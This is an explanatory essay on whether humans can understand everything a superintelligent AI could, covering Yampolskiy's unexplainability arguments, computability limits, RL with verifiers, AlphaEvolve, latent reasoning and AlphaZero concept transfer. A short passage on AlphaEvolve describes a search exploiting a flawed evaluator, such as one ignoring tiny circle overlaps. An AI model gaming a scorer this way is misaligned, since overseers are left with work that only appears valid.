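*Are Human Brains Universal* is an online debate about whether anything useful is permanently beyond human civilisation. According to the opening post, humans have built rockets, which chimpanzees could never do, but there seems to be nothing equally useful that a superintelligence could do and humans could not do before the end of the universe. A superintelligence would get there faster, perhaps by centuries. The post counts only what humans could do without building human-level AI. Without this condition, as one reply observes, any problem that such an AI solved would by definition count as one that humans could solve.

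The best argument for universality is that the gap between chimpanzees and humans seems to have no equivalent above humans. Its weakness is that people may be unable to name an achievement beyond human understanding simply because they can't conceive of one.

The best argument that humans can't understand everything a machine can comes from the board game Go. According to one reply, sometimes the only good answer to why one move is better than another is "Because AlphaGo says so" (AlphaGo is Google DeepMind's Go program). As with the shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube, there may be no simple pattern. The reason for a move might consist of millions of possible continuations, with no shorter summary. A person could check any one of them but could not take in the whole reason. Someone may yet find a simpler explanation for a particular move, but there is no guarantee that every good move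 has one.

Other participants argue about differences between people. One doubts that the threshold for understanding everything happens to lie at the level of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Another replies with the untested claim that almost anyone in the discussion could understand one of Tao's theorems, given a lifetime and experts to answer their questions.

Patel put a similar objection to Deutsch, citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people have trouble with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that so many people could not all have defective hardware, so the cause must be what they have learned and what they want to learn. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. This may be true of many people, but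 if every failure to learn can be put down to a lack of motivation or preparation, it is hard to see what evidence could show that someone was unable to understand something.

### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible machines

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes nearly the opposite view to Deutsch. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI will make some decisions that it cannot explain accurately in a form people can understand. He calls this unexplainability. He also argues that people will be unable to fully understand some of the accurate explanations it does give, which he calls incomprehensibility.

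His example is a network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and the network's weights is accurate, but the applicant would learn little from it. An explanation limited to the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter ones, including the empty string, so no method can give every three-bit string its own shorter code. The same is true at any length. If an explanation is a compressed version of a decision, some decisions have no explanation shorter than themselves.

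The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are among the incompressible ones. An explanation can also be good even if it leaves things out. A meteorologist can explain a storm without giving the position of every air molecule, but that explanation would fail Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy. So would people's explanations of their own choices. Yampolskiy accepts this and regards unexplainability as a limit on every sufficiently complex mind.

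Yampolskiy's most ambitious argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states roughly that any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Yampolskiy maps each AI decision onto a conjecture about whole numbers and each explanation onto a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

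The mapping doesn't support this conclusion. Gödel's theorem concerns what a given system can prove, and mathematicians can often use a stronger system to prove what they can't prove in a weaker one. The argument also works only if at least one actual decision corresponds to an unprovable statement, and Yampolskiy doesn't show that one does.

One natural way of turning a program's decisions into statements always produces statements that can be proved. Suppose a program rejects a loan application. The complete record of the program's steps proves the statement "this program, given this application, outputs a rejection", even though the record might contain a trillion steps and help nobody understand the decision. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar observation when he argued that a computation is a special kind of mathematical deduction. Whether the rejection was a good decision is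 a different question, but if some fact about that were unprovable by any acceptable means, the machine would have no proof of it either.

Yampolskiy warns that his mapping might not preserve the meaning of the decisions. If it doesn't, a conjecture being unprovable is no reason to think that the corresponding decision lacks an explanation.

His argument about size is more convincing. He points out that a machine might hold a trillion items in short-term memory, while a person holds only a handful. He argues that some of its explanations would therefore be too long or complicated for anyone to follow in practice, even if a person with infinite time could manage. Gödel's theorem does not strengthen this argument, which is about resource limits.

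### Limits that machines share

Gödel's theorem applies to any machine that derives statements from a fixed, consistent set of rules of the kind he described. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that it doesn't apply to people, because human mathematicians can see that their own rules are consistent. Aaronson lists the usual objections. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before, as the logician Gottlob Frege was about his own system. The theorem also doesn't prevent a computer from matching people if the computer may make occasional mistakes, as people do.

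The halting problem also limits machines, since no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Logicians have described an imaginary device that could get around this limit. Its first step takes one second, the next takes half a second, the one after that takes a quarter, and so on. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the device finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds and can determine whether a program ever stops. Fox's argument from physics is a reason to think nobody could build one.

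People can sometimes understand something they can't compute. Deutsch told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties.

A third limit, intractability, concerns problems that a computer can solve in principle but only with an impossible amount of work. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel asked how hard it is to find a proof of a given length. A computer could try every string of n bits and check whether it encodes a valid proof. There are 2<sup>n</sup> such strings, or about 10<sup>301</sup> for n = 1,000. A machine that checked a billion billion strings a second would need about 10<sup>283</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

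Greater speed barely helps with exhaustive search, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings to check. A machine that runs a billion (about 2<sup>30</sup>) times faster can search strings only 30 bits longer in the same time. If people could try every proof of up to 50 bits, the machine could try every proof of up to 80 bits.

Gödel wondered whether there might be a much better method than trying every possibility. This became the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n<sup>2</sup>. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. If the two classes are the same, and the method for solving NP problems is fast enough in practice, a machine could find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable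 length. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume the classes are different. In that case no machine, however intelligent, has an efficient method that works on every problem in NP.

A machine could still do very well on particular problems. The obvious way to factor an n-digit number into primes is to try every possible divisor, which takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The best method Aaronson describes reduces the exponent to about the cube root of n. For large numbers, that saves far more work than a billionfold increase in speed would. To go far beyond people on problems like these, a machine would need better ideas as well as faster chips. Even with both, it could not solve the halting problem, and if P and NP are different, it could not solve every hard puzzle quickly.

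### When more becomes different

Aaronson gives an extreme example of how much quantity can matter. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply to each. The table is finite, so in principle a computer could use it to pass for a person. But it would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, while a human brain can give similar replies. Computability theory doesn't account for this difference in size.

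Most differences between people and machines are much smaller than this, and tools can remove many of them. A machine that does arithmetic a trillion times faster than a person doesn't have a different kind of mind, and people can use it. Differences in memory are harder to remove. Notes help when someone can split a problem into parts, solve each one separately and write down a short result. They help much less when the answer depends on how thousands of parts affect one another and no summary captures those effects. The person has all the information on paper but still can't see why the answer is right.

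Time limits can also turn a difference in degree into a practical difference in kind. If a machine can design a drug in a day and people would need a thousand years, human researchers alone can't produce it in time for any patient alive now. Deutsch's argument does not rule out gaps like this, and such gaps are enough for the weaker form of the first step in the five-step argument.

Even so, the comparison between humans and chimpanzees may exaggerate the gap. A chimpanzee cannot learn rocket science from a human teacher, but people might be able to learn how the drug works once the machine has found it. How much they could learn would depend on whether the result has an explanation short enough for a person to follow.

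## How can a system trained on human data get past what humans know?

A language model first learns by predicting text, nearly all of it written by people. A model that did this perfectly would write what people write, with the same mistakes and gaps in knowledge. This suggests that a system trained on human data can at best match the people it learned from.

A learner that only copies people is limited by their ability. If chess players find the good move in some position 40% of the time, a perfect imitator will also find it 40% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If several experts each answer an equal share of the questions in the training data, a perfect imitator's average score equals the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

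Even plain imitation may lead a little further than this suggests. Nobody has read as much as a large language model, so a model that matched each author's knowledge of their own field would know more than any single person. Some text also records facts that its author could not have predicted. For example, when a chemist copies measurements from an instrument into a table, a model could predict those numbers well only if it had learned something about the chemicals that the chemist might not know. It is unclear how much models learn this way, and developers have more deliberate ways to get beyond human knowledge.

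### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that outplayed the people they had learned from. They took human games from the website Lichess, using only those of players below a certain rating, and trained a small language model to predict the next move in the written record of each game. They never showed the model a board or told it the rules. To measure its strength, they had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its lower settings.

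The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. A player with a 450-point advantage normally scores more than 90% against the weaker player, so the first model's gain is large. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it has learned. At temperature T, it in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them so they add up to 1. If a model has learned to give a good move 40% and three different blunders 20% each, it plays the good move 57% of the time at temperature 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature works like having the players vote on each move and playing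 the winner. The chess models outplayed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, and most of the benefit came from a few positions in which a blunder would have badly hurt their chances.

A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If most players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that players in the 1500 group varied less in their choice of moves, and think this is why the model trained on their games did not improve. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

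The follow-up paper *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. In skill selection, a model answers each question as the best expert on that subject would. Skill generalization is the most interesting of the three for the knowledge limit, because a model that combined facts from people who never met might reach a conclusion that none of them had drawn. Voting alone can't do that, because it only works when the right answer is already the most popular one.

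### Learning from self-play

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Training repeated the following cycle.

1. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.

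2. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

3. It adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates move closer to the actual result.

4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves still.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat a stronger predecessor, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11.

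AlphaGo Zero is the clearest proof that a machine can go beyond human knowledge without learning from human examples. It rediscovered Go opening patterns that people had developed over centuries, but later played others more often. Researchers have used its successor, AlphaZero, to study whether such networks also form concepts that people lack.

Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game exactly, because the rules define it completely. Every game also has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce some evidence about which moves are better. As the program improves, its opponent improves equally. A chemist looking for a cancer drug has no such opponent, and no simulation of the human body is accurate enough to replace a clinical trial.

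### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Developers use a related method to train language models on mathematics and programming. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a collection of problems whose answers a verifier can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful attempts.

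A popular algorithm called GRPO decides how much to change by comparing the attempts with one another. It gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems beyond its reach. This raises the question of whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

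Researchers try to answer this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99%. Now suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model solves six of the problems on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

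### Does this training create new abilities?

Real models often behave like this example. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

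Yue and colleagues took 25 of the hardest problems that one base model had solved from a set of school mathematics problems. They read the reasoning behind its correct answers and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the problems, so the base models were not just guessing. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems it could solve.

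*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that require many steps and tool use. In a simulated online shop, one base model completed more than 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its trained version. Training increased the share of tasks the model always completed from 0% to 26%, but it also increased the share it never completed from 12% to 44%. The comparison is limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because the released models had gone through several kinds of training and the researchers gave the base models extra help with using the tools.

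A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles are easiest to solve forwards from the starting number, and others backwards from the result. During reinforcement learning, a model that had seen both strategies learned which to use for each puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had seen only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% and never developed the other.

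Other researchers have trained models to do things they could not do before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier method called ProRL did this on puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional shapes. Their own experiment is a cleaner test because it uses a programming notation they invented, which could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The notation is for puzzles based on an old computer game, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. In one family of these puzzles, the base model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each.

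Ordinary reinforcement learning failed there because every attempt earned zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Once the model had made a little progress, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. It had learned a procedure it almost certainly could not carry out before.

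Sun and colleagues found that trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of familiar skills, but badly on problems that needed an unconventional approach. Results were similar on *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems designed to separate these cases, where accuracy stayed near zero in most of the settings that required a new strategy.

Some of the disagreement may come from the order of training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a small model at different stages of its basic training. On school mathematics problems, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The range of solvable problems narrowed only when the researchers had first trained the model to copy written solutions. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, since the mathematics models that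 Yue and colleagues studied had also gone straight from basic training to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and a base model sometimes needs more than that to catch up with the model trained by reinforcement learning.

The reward matters too. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Walder and Karkhanis trained models to maximise pass@k, so that a group of attempts earned credit if any one of them succeeded. This kept the attempts more varied and increased the number of problems the models solved at least once. Cai and colleagues instead showed their models a stronger model's solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the models could solve, and then used reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. However, the new ideas may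 have come from the stronger model, so this is partly distillation.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how most of these results fit together. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the string by one place and one that adds three to its first digit. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models, but it raised the third model's score from 0% to about 48%. Before that training, the third model had solved only 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

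So reinforcement learning needs some success to build on, but very little. Whether a solution was "already in" the base model therefore matters less, because a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, including proofs nobody has written. Suppose a solution needs five independent ideas and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of finding each. It will find all five about once in 3.2 million attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each idea to 1 in 2, the model will find all five about once in 32 attempts. Training only made existing behaviours more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach.

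Nobody has shown how far a sequence of such steps can go. The models in these experiments had at most about 35 billion adjustable numbers, and the leading developers train larger models for much longer. The AI proofs of 2026 show that systems built on human text can get past what humans know, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Searching with a model and a scoring program

A system can also make discoveries without changing the model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs by a process similar to natural selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, a second program that scores proposed solutions. For example, if the problem is to fit circles into a square, the evaluator could check that no circles overlap and add up their sizes.

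*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. It gives some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes changes, and an evaluator scores the results. The best programs are then used as starting points for the next round. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, but a language model has been trained on enough code to propose changes that might work. The method can work even if most of the proposals fail, because the evaluator filters out the failures.

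One early result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 needs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists more practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. The models had learned from human code, but when combined with an evaluator they found programs that people had not found.

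The method works best when a slightly better program earns a slightly better score. If the evaluator can only accept or reject, as a proof checker does, the search gets no information about which failures came close. The search will also exploit any mistake in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator that ignored tiny overlaps between circles would reward programs for overlapping them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, so much of the human work had moved from finding a solution to defining what counted as one.

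### Reasoning without words

Most language models reason by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. If human language limits what people can think, it might limit these models too. Words carry much less information than a model's internal state can hold. GPT-2, a small model, chooses each token from about 50,000 possibilities, so a token carries at most about 16 bits. The internal vector from which it chooses the token contains at least 768 numbers, which could hold thousands of bits.

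*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Coconut that reasons without writing its steps in words. It feeds the model's last internal vector straight back in as the next input. In a maze, a model reasoning in words has to write "left" or "right" and then follow that path, while a vector can keep both possibilities open for several steps. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

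This departs from human language less than it may seem to. An ordinary language model also computes with vectors before it produces each word, and it can look back at many of the vectors it computed earlier. Coconut's vectors come from a network that learned from human text. A similar system called CODI stays even closer to language. Its developers train its internal states to match those of a model that reasons in words, according to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). That study used small models, with up to about four billion adjustable numbers, and trained them on data that included written reasoning.

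People can also keep several paths open by writing them down on paper, so the advantages found so far concern resource limits. A vector could in principle represent a distinction that no language has a word for, but a model will develop such a distinction only if it helps with something the training rewards. Not being limited to words lets a model reason in more ways, but it gives the model no evidence about which of them are correct.

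### The era of experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, think developers should rely much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that AI will soon have little more to learn from human data in fields such as science, programming and mathematics. A model can absorb what people have written only once, and the data doesn't contain discoveries people have yet to make. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a more capable agent can attempt harder things and learn from the results.

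Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in January 2026 in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced an investment in April. The company made a deal with Google Cloud for computing power in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*) and gave six senior recruits the title of cofounder in September (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). These announcements concern money, computers and staff, so they don't show that the method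 works outside games.

The best reply to Silver and Sutton is that a system without human data may never get started. AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play because every game of Go has a winner. A system that types random symbols into a proof checker will almost never produce a proof of anything interesting, and Qu's experiment shows what happens to reinforcement learning when there are no successes. Human data supplies the first successes. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more.

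According to this reply, imitation alone does eventually stop improving a system, but having learned from people doesn't have to hold the system back afterwards. Ineffable Intelligence could still prove this wrong by building a system that learns from scratch and reaches advanced mathematics or science, perhaps by setting itself very easy problems first.

Sutton's more recent views raise another difficulty. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent can't practise for the real world as AlphaGo Zero practised for Go. It would have to learn from reality, where crops take months to grow and a drug trial takes years.

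### Where a verifier exists

Averaging needs no verifier, but it cannot take a model far beyond what people collectively know. Self-play, reinforcement learning on checkable problems and program search can all go further, but each depends on a verifier or a scoring program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists passed tests, valid proofs and simulator results among the things that can earn a reward. The quality of these checks varies greatly from field to field.

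| Field | What checks an answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Go, chess and similar games | The rules | Few problems outside games have such clear rules |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Mathematics problems with known answers | Comparison with the answer | Bad reasoning can reach a correct answer |
| Software | Automated tests | Tests miss some bugs |
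| Circuit design, scheduling and other optimisation | A formula or a simulator | The simulator may differ from reality |
| Chemistry, biology and medicine | Experiments | Experiments are slow and expensive |
| History, philosophy, law and most of politics | Mainly human judgment | Experts disagree, and may share the same mistakes |

*SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. Developers can use human ratings there, or a second model trained to predict them, but this brings back a version of the imitation ceiling. If the judges cannot recognise a good idea, the system gets no reward for it and will learn to produce answers they rate higher.

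A proof checker, by contrast, accepts any valid proof, even one that no person would have thought of or could follow. Training against a verifier therefore removes one reason to expect machines to keep to human ways of thinking, as the second step of the five-step argument requires. But people still choose the problems and write most of the verifiers, so the method is much better suited to finding unexpected answers to human questions than to finding questions that no human could ask.

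## Do AI systems form concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. AlphaGo won the game, and people still discuss move 37 as an example of superhuman knowledge.

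A single brilliant move is weak evidence of a new concept. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people had missed, or its search may just have found that the move worked in that position. A concept should also apply in other positions, so a better test is to extract it from the machine and see whether people can learn to use it.

The results of such tests are easy to misread, because a concept that people lack would be evidence of a conceptual limit only if they could never learn it. A concept is *new* to people if nobody has thought of it but they can learn it fairly easily once shown it. It is *hard* if they learn it slowly or only in part, and *impossible* if no amount of teaching would work.

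### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct experiment used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely by self-play, for unfamiliar ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

For any chess position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of the same length, which defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If the concept were (0, 2, −1) and the activations were (5, 3, 1), the score would be 0 × 5 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In one of the layers they studied, the lists have 16,384 entries.

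To find concepts that nobody had labelled, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated best with continuations it rated worse. They looked for a concept v that satisfied this condition at every step t:

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

Here z<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations along the best continuation and z<sup>−</sup> for those along a worse one. For a concept that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured concepts with fewer nonzero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

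This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

1. *Teachability.* Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

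2. *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares a concept with a sample of human games, not with everything chess players know. It could therefore pass an idea that grandmasters already understand but seldom have a chance to use.

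The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
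|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table lists the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, but the gain calculated from the puzzle counts is about 9 percentage points. Overall, the grandmasters improved from 25% correct to 47%.

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts after the lesson, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a cruder calculation is less decisive. If the lessons had no effect, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would go up about 5% of the time. Each concept had only four puzzles before the lesson, so one more correct answer would raise that score by 25 percentage points. No comparison group of grandmasters took both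 tests without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the second test, or from the players realising that they should look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

One of AlphaZero's concepts combines two old ideas, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, in a way the grandmasters found surprising. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one line of play, that small weakness later allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally considered a bad trade. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

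AlphaZero probably has some chess ideas that were new to the world's best players, and they could learn at least part of them. The experiment could not have found a concept that people can't learn, because the researchers chose concepts they expected to be teachable. No person tried to learn the concepts they rejected, so we don't know whether people could.

### How professional Go players changed

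Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They rated every move with KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person:

decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

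If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's choice 52%, the decision quality is 97%.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. A game that first departed from earlier games at move 10 would score 50, and one that did so at move 25 would score 35.

Human Go players' decisions had barely improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory. They improved sharply after superhuman programs appeared and became available in 2016 and 2017, and players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Their novel moves improved as well. Before the programs, these moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves on average, compared with about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

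Players seem to have learned something general about good play, rather than simply memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by looking for improvement where memory would not help. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had also improved. Moves after move 20 had improved too, although by then 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. These tests don't show which concepts the players learned.

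*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In another study the review discusses, younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

People are still far behind AI at Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, which predicts the chance of winning from the difference between two players' ratings, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of this gap may come from ideas that are hard for people to learn, but a program that examines many more sequences of moves than a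 person can would have a large advantage even if it used only human concepts.

### Do capable models converge on the same concepts?

AI systems might have few concepts that people lack. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are likewise partial records of the same world, so a system that learns enough from either should arrive at much the same description of it.

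Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. If these reasons are right, and human brains face similar problems, machines and people should form many of the same concepts.

The researchers measured convergence by checking whether two models treat the same things as similar. Suppose one model processes photographs and another processes their captions. For a photograph of a beagle, the researchers find the ten other photographs whose activations are closest to it in the first model. They then find the ten other captions closest to the beagle's caption in the second model. If four of those captions belong to photographs in the first set, the beagle's score is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all items.

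Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, despite having learned only from text. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that specialised systems might not converge, and that researchers may be pushing AI towards human-like designs because they are trying to build human-like systems.

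Later tests have made it less clear whether models become more similar as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined how much similarity arises by chance. Researchers can estimate this by shuffling the data so that the items no longer correspond, then measuring the similarity that remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results: after correcting for chance, larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend, so models may still be converging overall.

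*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. They scored 0.864 before any training and 0.612 after it. Networks with similar designs can therefore look alike before they have learned anything about the world, and training made these networks less alike. The models in the study agreed more in how they represented their inputs than in how they reasoned from them.

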